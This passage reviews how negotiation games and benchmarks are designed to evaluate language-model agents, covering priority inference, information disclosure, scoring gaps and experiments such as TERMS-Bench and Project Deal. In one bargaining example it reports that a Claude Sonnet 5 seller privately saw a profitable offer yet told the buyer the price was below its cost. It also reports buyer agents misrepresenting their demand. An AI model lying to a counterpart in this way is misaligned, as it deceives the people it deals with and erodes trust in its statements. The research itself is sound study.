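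The camping game is even further from the theorem's conditions. No money changes hands, only six priority orders are possible, and both players know that an even split beats walking away. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result therefore can't explain the points that players miss in it. But in a game about a single price, a researcher should expect even excellent agents to miss some sales where the buyer values the item only slightly more than the seller does.

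### Working out a partner's priorities

Before anyone speaks in the camping game, a partner's six possible priority orders are equally likely. If the partner then says "firewood matters least to us" and the player has good reason to believe it, only two orders remain: water, then food, then firewood; or food, then water, then firewood.

The value of learning that a partner ranks firewood last depends on the listener's own priorities. If the listener ranks firewood first, the pair can reach the maximum of 42 joint points however the partner ranks food and water, so the listener can start proposing trades. If the listener also ranks firewood last, the maximum is lower. It is 36 when both rank food and water in the same order and 39 when their orders are reversed, so the listener should next ask about food and water.

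The partner may be lying, however. Suppose that people make this statement with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false. The prior chance that firewood is the partner's lowest priority is 1/3, because two of the six orders put it there. Bayes' rule gives the chance after hearing the statement:

(0.8 × 1/3) / (0.8 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3) = 0.8

Belief therefore rises from 1/3 to 0.8. The two orders that fit the statement now have a 40% chance each, and the other four have 5% each. The figure is very sensitive to how often people lie:

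| Chance of the statement if true | Chance of the statement if false | Belief after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 33% |

In the last row, people say the same thing whether or not it is true, so the listener learns nothing. A researcher with both the dialogues and the private sheets can estimate these probabilities by counting.

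*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that infers its partner's priorities from offers as well as remarks. For each possible set of priorities, it calculates how much the partner's offer would be worth to the partner, and compares that with what a gradually conceding negotiator would probably be asking for at that stage. A language model turns the partner's remarks into simple signals, such as a preference for one issue. The method assumes that people express a preference for an issue with probability proportional to its weight. Under the camping game's values of 5, 4 and 3, hearing "we'd like firewood" would raise the chance that firewood comes first only from 33% to 42%, which seems about right for such a vague remark.

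Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a negotiation among six parties over a sports facility, with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. Over 500 runs of each version, all six parties agreed 37% of the time when the agents made no explicit estimates, 56% when they all learned from offers alone, and 62% when they also used what the others said. Most of the improvement came from the offers. When the model just guessed the others' scores, its average error was almost as low as the full method's, but full agreement fell to 32%. Konishi and colleagues assume that statements are broadly truthful and leave deception for later work. To address it, they suggest giving less weight to remarks that don't fit the speaker's offers.

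### Whether language models can read and use priorities

*Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as readers of other people's negotiations, with 35 tasks using four human corpora, including the camping dialogues. On the harder of two groups of questions about priorities, GPT-4 was right 82.5% of the time and GPT-3.5 63.8%. Four smaller open models scored between 31% and 54%; guessing among three items would give about 33%. Reading more of the conversation helped models infer the partner's priorities but made them worse at recalling their own, which the prompt had stated at the start.

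*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) set a harder task with 395 of the camping dialogues. After every round, the model had to give a player's complete order of priorities, as far as the conversation had revealed it, and what the other player would believe that order to be. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 63.3% of the orders and 58.2% of the beliefs right, while people got 91.1% of each. GPT-4 was right about beliefs throughout a dialogue only 14.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for people. Models often named an item when the correct answer was that the conversation had not yet revealed one. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's score for orders was 62.8% with one wording of the question and 20.1% with another.

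The human figure needs careful interpretation because graduate students based the answer key on what the conversation suggested, not on the private sheets. In one dialogue, a player says that food is important but later asks for all the firewood and only one package of food. The students then moved firewood to the top of that player's list in the key, although the player's assigned order never changed. A model that believed a bluff could therefore score as correct, so the benchmark measures how well a model follows a conversation, not whether it can detect deception.

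Both studies tested models that are now far out of date, and identifying priorities no longer seems to be the main difficulty. Kwon and colleagues had already noticed that models also had trouble acting on what a partner told them. When a partner said they could make fire easily and would give up all the wood, the models failed to use this in their counteroffers.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, such as price, colour and warranty, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked summary of what the other wanted. Each side's score runs from 0 at its walk-away point to 1 for its ideal deal.

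| Who saw the other side's ranking | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's score fell, and although that could be chance with 100 negotiations per condition, the seller clearly didn't benefit. The models' written reasoning shows that they understood the information, often before the halfway point. Sellers then moved their offers towards what the buyer wanted without getting much in return. The final price depended heavily on the first price mentioned and only weakly on how much either side cared about price.

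Cosentino and colleagues also made the agents name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. This made the proposals tidier but did not make the deals more efficient, and when both sides were informed, failures rose from 13% to 20%. Testing only whether an agent can guess what its partner wants would not have revealed these results, so researchers need to check the agent's offers as well.

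### How much to tell each side

Newer models can use what they know about a partner's priorities, but sometimes so aggressively that the deal suffers. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in three settings. They kept the games and instructions fixed and changed only what each agent knew about the others. At the lowest level of disclosure, agents knew only their own values. The table gives the other two levels.

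| Setting | Coarse information | Exact information |
|---|---|---|
| Trade: two agents swap units of two resources, in up to eight messages (90 markets) | The partner's ranking of the resources | The partner's value for each unit |
| Bargaining: a buyer and a seller settle one price in two, four or six messages (15 pairs of values, with each side starting once) | Confirmation that some price would suit both | The seller's cost and the buyer's value |
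| Double auction: three buyers and three sellers each submit one price, with no revisions (30 markets) | Rankings of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs | All values and costs |

In most of the experiments, copies of one model took every role, and each agent had instructions to maximise its own gain.

One market built to their recipe shows how seeing the other side's exact values can lower the total gain. Agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and values them at 5 and 95 points each. Agent B has one X and three Y, and values them at 55 and 45. If A gives three X for three Y, A gains 270 points and B gains 30, for the maximum total of 300. If B knows only that A prefers Y, this swap is an obvious proposal. But if B can see A's exact values, B can work out that A would still gain by giving all three X for a single Y. B then gains 120, four times as much as before, but A gains only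 80 and the total falls to 200.

Results varied widely between models. The next table gives Erdogan and colleagues' main figures for the move from coarse to exact information. Trade and auction scores are percentages of the maximum total gain. Bargaining scores come from the six-message games and run from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split of the gains.

| Setting | Model | Coarse | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
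| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Bargaining | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Bargaining | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
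| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

GPT-6 Sol's fall in trade fits the worked example. In markets where B could extract more from A, exact values raised the number of counteroffers per negotiation from 0.63 to 1.50, counting only those that helped their proposer but lowered the total gain. B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum, while A's fell by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 started with poorer trades, and exact values helped it find better ones, so both of its agents gained.

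The researchers compare two scores to separate finding a good deal from agreeing on one. Candidate quality is the score of the best workable offer anyone made during the negotiation, whether or not the other side accepted it. Realised performance is the score of the final outcome. The realisation gap is the difference between them. In the worked example, if someone proposed the three-for-three swap but the agents settled on three for one, candidate quality would be 100%, realised performance 67% and the gap 33 points.

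Exact information often widened this gap. In six-message bargaining, it raised Grok 4.7's candidate quality from 0.79 to 0.97, meaning someone usually proposed a nearly equal split. Its agents also agreed every time, up from 80%. But the side that moved first usually took most of the gains. Sellers received 98.7% of them when they moved first and 17.4% when they moved second. In the auctions, candidate quality measures how much the pairs formed by the submitted prices could have gained. It stayed above 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, yet over a third of the possible gains were lost because sellers asked for more than buyers offered and had no second round to correct this.

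A high candidate score doesn't prove that an agent recognised the good offer when it appeared. Still, a developer can use the comparison to narrow down the problem. A low candidate score suggests trouble finding trades, while a wide gap suggests trouble agreeing on them.

Exact values helped more as the task grew. With ten resources instead of two, they improved the offers of all ten models and the outcomes of nine, and GPT-5.1's result rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. A mediator given the exact values, a third copy of the model told to maximise the total, came close to the best possible result. Conversation could partly replace disclosure. On a small set of six markets, extending the talks from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's result by 30.6 points when agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 when they knew everything. This is good evidence that the hidden-information version tests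 something the open version doesn't.

Mixed pairs of models showed several of the same effects. Exact information lowered the results of all six pairings in the auctions, by 4.9 to 14.6 points. In bargaining, it helped every pairing when the buyer's value was only slightly above the seller's cost. The earlier theory suggests why such sales easily fail. Agents knew that both numbers were drawn evenly from between 20 and 100. Under those conditions, the best procedure would complete a sale only if the value exceeded the cost by at least 20, and in the study's narrowest markets the difference was 15 or less.

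In one of these narrow markets, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling GPT-5.1 an item that cost the seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer. The buyer offered 25. The seller noted in its private reasoning that this would bring a profit of 2.6, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer concluded that the true cost was probably above 25 and made a last offer of 26, which the seller refused, leaving both with nothing. Erdogan and colleagues don't claim that the lie caused the failure, but the exchange shows how a false statement can end up in a partner's reasoning.

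These results come from markets chosen to contain a worthwhile trade, and from models running at low reasoning effort. The researchers measured variation between markets but not between repeated runs of the same market. The sizes of the effects may well change in other settings. It seems safer to conclude that the effects differ greatly between models, and a designer who wants to compare models should report the test's level of disclosure.

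### Comparing agents with a Bayesian benchmark

Another way to judge agents is to calculate what ideal negotiators would do with the same private information. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, July 2026) does this for a supply contract. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, and the seller starts by treating the two as equally likely.

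The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy, given what it believes, and both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after seeing each other's moves. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pose as one with low demand, since a seller who knew the truth would charge more, while a buyer with low demand has a reason to prove that its demand is low. Ideal negotiators would settle in 1.25 rounds on average.

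Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each model played against itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, but took an average of 2.98 rounds. The game reduces the value of later deals, and after that reduction the agents kept 66.2% of the maximum, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark. This loss depends on discount rates that the researchers wrote into the prompts. A round between two programs takes seconds, so a company might lose much less in practice. Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test.

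The opening offers show how the agents handled private information. The most efficient order is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. Buyers who moved first asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, which largely revealed their demand, as the benchmark predicts. Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units, a compromise that suits neither kind of buyer. An ideal seller would offer a contract that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and learn the buyer's demand from the answer.

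Liang and Xu also classified the buyers' turns. Low-demand buyers tried to signal their situation at an average rate of 64.7%, compared with 21.9% for high-demand buyers. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones at a rate of 13.8%, while low-demand buyers posed as high-demand ones at a rate of 1.3%. Both differences are in the direction that theory predicts. But the agents posed least when the buyer was impatient, which is when theory predicts the most posing. They seem to have followed the general direction of the incentives without adjusting to their strength.

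### Faults in the design and how to spot them

An experiment can go wrong if one side's private information reaches the other before anyone speaks. This can happen when a program puts both sides' private information into one prompt, copies an agent's private reasoning into the shared history, or uses an example that always has the same priority order. To guard against this in their bargaining game, Erdogan and colleagues gave each agent its own information card and shared only the public messages.

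A simple way to check for a leak is to ask the agent for the partner's priority order before the conversation starts. In the camping game, it should be right about once in six tries. Over 600 games, it should make around 100 correct guesses, and as many as 130 would be very unlikely without a leak. The researcher can also change the partner's sheet and leave everything else alone. If the agent's opening messages change systematically, the agent has information it shouldn't have.

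The selection of games can also leak information. If every game in a training set has a profitable deal, an agent can learn that one always exists, even though it is told otherwise.

Early disclosure is harder to classify as a fault, because openness is sometimes the best strategy. But if both agents state their full priorities in the first exchange, as language models that readily disclose their limits may do, they have little left to infer, and the rest of the negotiation tests only whether they can do arithmetic and divide the items. People are often more guarded. In one of the camping dialogues that Chan and colleagues annotated, two players spend two full rounds asking each other what they need before either gives a real answer.

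Researchers can spot this by recording when agents first reveal each priority and comparing short conversations with long ones. If agents reach equally good deals in two messages and in twelve, they are probably not learning much from the conversation. Forbidding them to state their priorities would make the conversation unnatural, so it seems better to include partners who withhold or misstate some of theirs, so that an agent can't count on a full and honest answer.

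Using one model for both sides causes a different problem. If a single instance writes both players' lines, it can see both sheets, and one player may respond to a need that the other hasn't mentioned. Separate instances remove that leak but still share tendencies. In Liang and Xu's study, Qwen3-Max buyers took 91.4% of the gains against Qwen3-Max sellers but only 61.2% against Gemini-3-Pro sellers. Much of the buyers' apparent skill came from the sellers' weakness, and Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller when the three companies' best models played each other. Testing each model in both roles against several partners would have exposed this from the start.

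## Choosing between a lifelike scenario and a controlled one

A designer can use the same payoffs and hidden information in very different scenarios. For example, the camping game could keep its 5, 4 and 3 points but replace the food, water and firewood with red, green and blue tokens. The best deals would be the same, but players would have much less to say about why they wanted particular tokens.

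Realism covers several choices that a designer can make independently: whether the items mean anything to the players, whether players write freely or pick messages from a menu, whether the list of terms is open or closed, whether preferences are the players' own or assigned, and whether players have anything at stake in the outcome. The camping game, which most people would call the more realistic version, has a meaningful story, free text and small cash stakes, but it also has a closed list of terms and assigned preferences.

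### Items that mean something to the players

Lewis and colleagues had players divide books, hats and balls, with no story about why anyone would want them. Chawla and colleagues object that most of the resulting dialogues are just an exchange of offers, such as "i want the ball and 2 books". Players want hats only because the task assigned hats a value, so they have no other reasons to explain or dispute. The lack of a story is also useful, because nearly every sentence is about the division and few players arrive with strong views on what a hat is worth.

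In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) tried to get richer conversations by using real advertisements from Craigslist, a classified-ads site. Their corpus, CraigslistBargain, has 6,682 dialogues between people playing buyers and sellers. The table compares these dialogues with those from the other two games. Tokens are roughly words, and the last column is the product of the first two.

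| Game | Messages per dialogue | Tokens per message | Tokens per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, hats and balls | 6.6 | 7.6 | About 50 |
| CraigslistBargain | 9.2 | 15.5 | About 143 |
| Camping | 11.6 | 22 | About 255 |

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the story. Chawla and colleagues required at least ten messages and first showed players a video that encouraged them to discuss their preferences and argue from their needs. The two teams may also have counted tokens differently. Still, players could follow the video's advice only because the items gave them something to argue from. In the 396 camping dialogues the researchers labelled, players argued from their own needs in 964 of the 4,615 messages and from somebody else's, such as those of children on the trip, in 409.

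Meaningful items cause their own problem, because people already have opinions about them. Most would probably say that a camper needs water more than firewood, so a player whose sheet ranks water last would have to argue against common sense. If the designer used only priority orders that sounded natural, players could guess their partner's priorities without asking.

The camping game deals with this by making the packages extras on top of the basic supplies that everyone already has. Since nobody will go thirsty, one player can believably want more water for runs, while another hardly drinks water but likes a big fire. All six priority orders therefore make sense, so the researcher can assign them at random. Before the negotiation, players write down a reason for each item's place in their order, drawing on their own camping experience. Their reasons ranged from personal care to emergencies.

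Both players also have the same kind of task, so a dialogue system can learn from both sides of each conversation. In a sale, the buyer's messages are of limited use for training a seller.

The extras may not remove all of the bias. A researcher could check by showing the scenario, without a payoff sheet, to people outside the experiment and asking which item a camper would rank first. If far more than a third named water, the scenario would suggest the wrong top priority in most games. Players also used the extras in their arguments. Chawla and colleagues counted 131 messages that played down the partner's needs, for instance by suggesting that the basic supplies already gave the partner enough.

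A story also makes honesty harder to measure. A researcher can check "water is our lowest priority" against the player's sheet, but not "we have kids with us", because the player invented the kids. A study of lying would have to count only statements about priorities or add the background facts to the sheet.

### Free text, menus and formal offers

On a menu-based platform such as IAGO, each preset message has one known meaning, so the researcher can record exactly who revealed which preference and when. The researcher can also give every participant an agent with the same set of lines. But players can't hint, phrase something badly or make an argument the designer didn't think of. Doing well on such a platform shows that an agent can bargain, but not that it can understand what people write.

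A menu may also prompt players to do things they would otherwise forget. For example, a button for asking which item the partner likes best reminds players to find out, which could hide the fixed-pie bias the researcher wants to study.

Free text avoids this but is harder to analyse. He and colleagues used simple rules to convert each message into a coarse dialogue act, a short label for what the message does, plus any price it mentions. "I am willing to pay $15" becomes a proposal of 15. Their agent chooses its next act based on the sequence of earlier ones, then words it by adapting a message that a person wrote in a similar context. They wanted to train the agent's strategy without damaging its language, because earlier networks had started producing ungrammatical or repetitive text when researchers trained them to maximise a score.

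These labels omit much of the conversation. In one dialogue about a used television, the seller asks for $245 and offers free delivery if the buyer lives nearby. The label records the $245 counteroffer but not the delivery offer.

Another solution is to let people write freely but make them submit offers separately. Players in the camping game and CraigslistBargain chat, then enter the deal in a form that the partner can accept or reject. Bergemann and colleagues give language models separate offer commands for the same purpose. This makes scoring reliable, but it removes some useful vagueness. A negotiator outside the laboratory might mention a price to see how the other side reacts, without making clear whether it is an offer. In a game with formal commands, both sides know that a price mentioned in the chat isn't binding.

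### Side offers that the score leaves out

CraigslistBargain, built by He and colleagues, also has open terms. It uses 1,402 advertisements for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics, with three scenarios made from each. Both players see the listing price, and the buyer also gets a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. The instructions encouraged players to embellish the item and negotiate extras such as free delivery. One buyer agreed to buy a DVD player if the seller included some films, and another asked for a low price because the item was for a sick mother.

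The score, however, depends only on the price. If L is the listing price, T is the buyer's target and p is the final price, then:

m = (L + T) / 2

buyer's score = (m − p) / (m − T)

The seller's score is the negative of the buyer's. The buyer scores 1 at the target price, the seller scores 1 at the listing price, and both score 0 halfway between. In the television sale, the listing price was $275 and the buyer's target was $192, so the midpoint was $233.50. The players agreed on $225 with delivery included, so the buyer scored 0.20 and the seller −0.20.

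Suppose that delivery saved the buyer $20 and cost the seller only $5. In effect, the buyer paid $205 and the seller received $220. Their scores would be 0.69 and −0.33, which add up to 0.36 instead of zero, because the trade benefited them both. The price score misses this benefit because it counts only the price, as if the negotiation were purely distributive. An agent trained on that score would have no reason to look for such trades, and could learn to give away expensive extras for a slightly better price.

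The seller's score is also weak because the seller has no private minimum, so nobody knows the lowest price they would have accepted for the television. Bergemann and colleagues reuse the same advertisements, along with 930 products from Amazon's price history, and correct this by giving both sides a secret price limit. But their offer command has a field for a side offer, and the prompt encourages agents to explore bonuses and bundles. The payoff formula still counts only the price, so a seller's score doesn't fall if it promises free delivery to close a sale.

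A designer could put delivery on both sheets and give it a point value. The score would then be complete, but the players would no longer have thought of delivery themselves. A researcher who wants to know whether agents can invent new terms has to leave the list open and then read the transcripts or ask both parties what the extra terms were worth to them.

### Disputes and anger

Unlike the games discussed so far, the dialogues in the KODIS corpus start from a quarrel. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, describe the scenario as a dispute over a jersey that the buyer ordered online for a sick nephew. The buyer and seller have conflicting accounts of the purchase and are both angry. They negotiate over a full refund, the removal of a negative review and a formal apology.

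This scenario calls for skills that the camping game barely tests. An apology costs the seller no money, but the buyer may want it badly and the seller may resent giving it. An offer that would be reasonable between strangers can fail because it comes with an accusation. Researchers can track how each side's anger changes and whether people argue from their needs, their rights or their power over the other side. Kwon and colleagues used 248 of the corpus's human-human conversations to compare people with language models.

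Fixed terms don't suit some of this. A score sheet can give points for an apology, but "I'm sorry you feel that way" and a full admission of fault would both count as apologies. If the agent's job is to calm people down, a researcher would also need to ask the buyers whether they accepted the apology.

The anger is also partly acted, because none of the participants had bought the jersey. Kwon and colleagues warn that such role-play may not reflect how people behave in real disputes. Records of real complaints would contain real anger, but they wouldn't include a sheet showing what each side wanted most.

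### Partners that follow known rules

At the controlled end, the researcher can write the other side's behaviour as a set of formulas. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in TERMS-Bench, where an agent negotiates one price with a synthetic partner. The partner has a secret price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The agent sees only the partner's prices and messages, while the evaluator knows everything about the partner. The researchers call this making the environment the verifier, because the evaluator can calculate the best play against that partner and compare the agent's result with it, without asking a person or another model to judge.

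When the partner makes a new offer, it moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − limit) + noise

If a seller with a limit of $60 last asked for $100, and λ is 0.25, its next price is about $90. Urgency and a conciliatory stance raise λ, while an aggressive stance lowers it. Recent concessions by the agent also lower λ, so an agent that concedes quickly gets less in return. Once the program has chosen its move, GPT-5.2 puts it into words but can't change the price or the decision.

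Zhang and colleagues ran 13 language models through the same 1,800 negotiations, along with simple rule-based negotiators that always conceded a fixed percentage of the distance to their limit. The table shows some of the results for negotiations where a deal was possible, counting failures as zero gain.

| Agent | Share of the possible gains | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% |
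| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% |
| Rule that concedes 30% each time | 38.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% |

Almost every model closed nearly every deal, so the agreement rate is little help in judging which bargained best. The models were recent in spring 2026, but several companies have since released stronger ones.

Researchers can vary the controlled partner's wording while keeping its price rules the same. Some versions use wording that reflects their real stance, while matched versions stay noncommittal. All 13 models got a smaller share of the gains when the wording reflected the partner's stance. The loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points and was statistically clear for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made them bargain erratically.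 The effect of wording would be hard to isolate with human partners, because friendly people may also make different offers.

The researchers also gave each agent more information to find the cause of its losses. In one condition, the agent received the correct probabilities for the partner's hidden traits, and in another it learned the traits themselves. If an agent improves with the probabilities, it had trouble drawing conclusions from the conversation. If it improves only when it knows the traits, the cause was uncertainty. Any remaining gap to the best possible play comes from acting badly on good information. Such errors made up 98% of the total gap for GPT-4o-mini. For Claude Opus 4.6, they made up 29%, while uncertainty accounted for 53% and poor inference for 18%.

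TERMS-Bench can't test persuasion in the same way. The partner's formulas respond to the agent's offers, the time left and the partner's own traits, so a good argument doesn't get the agent a better deal. The rules draw on negotiation research but were not estimated from human behaviour. The best strategy against the program may not be the best one against a person. Zhang and colleagues name human studies and multi-issue games as the next steps.

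A more realistic version of the task used the prices of 831 real Amazon products instead of invented ones, and the agents were told what they were trading. The 11 models ranked much the same as before (rank correlation 0.90), but the loss from informative wording shrank for all of them, perhaps because a known market price gave the agents something firmer to rely on. Realistic details can therefore change a finding about how agents respond to language even when they barely change the models' ranking.

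Bergemann and colleagues control the protocol but let another language model play the other side. Their tournament used five models from 2025, and every pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, 200 of which had no price that suited both sides. OpenAI's o3 did best. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the others. It closed 95.6% of the sales that were possible and took 77.0% of the gains in those it completed.

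Models rarely broke their own price limits in this setting. When no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 as a seller did so most often, in 2.3% of cases on average, but it sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases when o3 was the buyer. TERMS-Bench could not have shown that o3 can push others into bad deals, because the partner in that benchmark never accepts a price beyond its limit. However, when two language models negotiate, it is hard to tell whether one bargained well or the other bargained badly.

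This tournament's prompt also recommended tactics such as aggressive opening offers, so the results partly show how well each model used that advice. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one type of goods and one protocol, without human partners, and that the results may not carry over to multi-issue bargaining.

### Real belongings and real tastes

Anthropic's Project Deal is at the lifelike end. Instead of receiving a payoff sheet, each of the 69 employees who took part talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting their users again. They made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods in person.

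A real market like this can't normally be repeated, since someone who has sold a snowboard can't sell it again. So Anthropic ran four markets in parallel, with the same people and belongings, and honoured the deals from only one. Participants ranked and rated the results of all four before learning which one counted, so they had a reason to take each seriously. In two markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In the other two, Opus represented everyone.

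The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer in two markets, for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. Nobody knows exactly what the bike was worth to the seller, but the seller gained $27 more with Opus whatever that value was. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus got an average of $2.68 more as a seller and paid an average of $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Anthropic notes that these figures cover only completed sales and could overstate the effect if Opus also found better opportunities.

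The seller's true value does matter for other measures, such as the share of the possible gains an agent won, which depends on what the item was worth to both sides. People's stated limits are only a rough guide to these values, because people may not have thought carefully about their limits or may have exaggerated them to make their agent bargain harder. A good price also doesn't show that the person wanted the item. For example, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

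Asking people how satisfied they are doesn't settle the question. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Anthropic says people didn't notice the disadvantage. But with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference for Opus.

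Project Deal's finding that instructions to bargain aggressively made little difference has a similar problem. Participants chose their own instructions, so the people who asked for aggression may have differed from the rest in other ways. They also set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained most of the extra $6 their items sold for. Anthropic describes the experiment as a pilot with volunteers, in a market that it didn't make especially competitive.

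Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. This time, Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

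Participants also ranked ten books, so the researchers could test how well the agents had understood each person's preferences. Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of them, compared with 50% for random guessing. With no ties, Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, would be 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22. Anthropic calls this agreement surprisingly good for such a short chat, but the agent still put about 18 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order.

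Suppose an agent trades one book for another because it predicts that its user would prefer the second. If its predictions were also 61% accurate on the trading floor, and the two books were a random pair, it would leave the user with a book they ranked lower about 39% of the time, though probably less often when the user felt strongly about the pair. These trades would still count as successes by the agent's own estimate of the user's tastes. This fits Anthropic's conclusion that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users, rather than because they traded badly.

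The user's own ranking isn't a perfect standard either, because people have to rank books they may not have read. In the camping game, a score of 19 is exact because the designer decided what each package was worth. With real preferences, the researcher has to estimate the values, and any error in the estimates becomes an error in the agent's score.

Researchers choose the stakes separately from the preferences. Players in the camping game earned money according to assigned values, which gave them a reason to care about the outcome and kept the score exact. But a bonus of a few cents a point can't reproduce the pressure of negotiating a salary, and researchers can't reasonably raise the stakes by letting a test agent lose someone's savings.

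### Choosing a design to fit the claim

A researcher can choose among these designs by starting with the claim and working back.

1. **Write a claim that could turn out to be false.** "This agent negotiates well" is too vague. "This agent finds trades when a human partner doesn't volunteer their priorities" says who the partner is and what counts as success.
2. **Work out what the score requires.** A share of the possible gains requires both sides' values, which normally means assigned preferences. A difference in price between two agents selling the same item does not, so real goods will do.
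3. **Make lifelike only what the claim depends on.** The claim about finding trades needs free text and human partners, but it doesn't need real belongings or open terms.
4. **Run a small pilot and read the transcripts.** If players keep agreeing on terms that the sheet doesn't value, add those terms as issues or stop treating the score as complete. If outsiders can guess the priorities from the story, change the story.

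The table applies this to some common claims.

| Claim | Suitable design | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds trades that its partner doesn't volunteer | A camping-style game with human partners | Whether it can learn what a real client wants |
| The agent loses because it misreads its partner, not because it acts badly on what it knows | A partner with known rules, as in TERMS-Bench | Whether people behave like the program |
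| One model can pressure another into a losing deal | Model against model, with formal offers and some games where no deal is right | How either would do against people |
| The agent understands its user's tastes | A chat, then a separate ranking by the user, as in Project Swap | Whether it bargains well |
| A better model gets its users better prices | Real goods in parallel markets with randomly assigned models, as in Project Deal | How much of the possible gain it won |
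| The agent can settle an argument with an angry customer | A dispute like the one in KODIS, with ratings from the customer | Whether real anger would change the result |

Some claims need two experiments. A company that wants an agent to sell its customers' used furniture needs to know both whether the agent understands the customers and whether it gets good prices. If it tests both at once with real furniture, it may not be able to explain a bad result. It could first give the agent exact price limits and test only the haggling, then repeat the test with limits the agent has to learn by talking to the customers. If the items and the buyers stay the same, a drop in performance would point to the agent's conversations with the customers.

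## Collecting human-human dialogues and what they record

The camping dialogues and the book, hat and ball dialogues both came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people did small tasks for pay. Lewis and colleagues collected thousands of short conversations there. Chawla and colleagues collected fewer but asked more of each person, because they also wanted to know who the negotiators were and how they felt afterwards.

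### One participant's twenty minutes

P1, the player who wanted water in the sample dialogue, would first have seen an advertisement for a 20-minute task paying up to $5. The pay was 30 cents for taking part, $1.70 if neither partner disconnected, and a bonus of up to $3 that depended on points. Only workers in the United States with at least 500 approved tasks and a 95% approval rate could join. Holding back most of the pay matters more here than in a survey, because anyone who leaves early also ruins their partner's dialogue.

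P1 then filled in a survey about age, gender, ethnicity and education and took two short personality tests. One measures whether people tend to seek good outcomes for both sides or mainly for themselves. It classed 463 of the 846 participants as prosocial, 364 as "proself" and 19 as neither. The other scores five broad traits, such as agreeableness. Without these answers, a researcher who found that friendly negotiators were more satisfied couldn't check whether friendly people simply give higher ratings. The survey has to come before the negotiation, since a bad deal could affect how people describe themselves.

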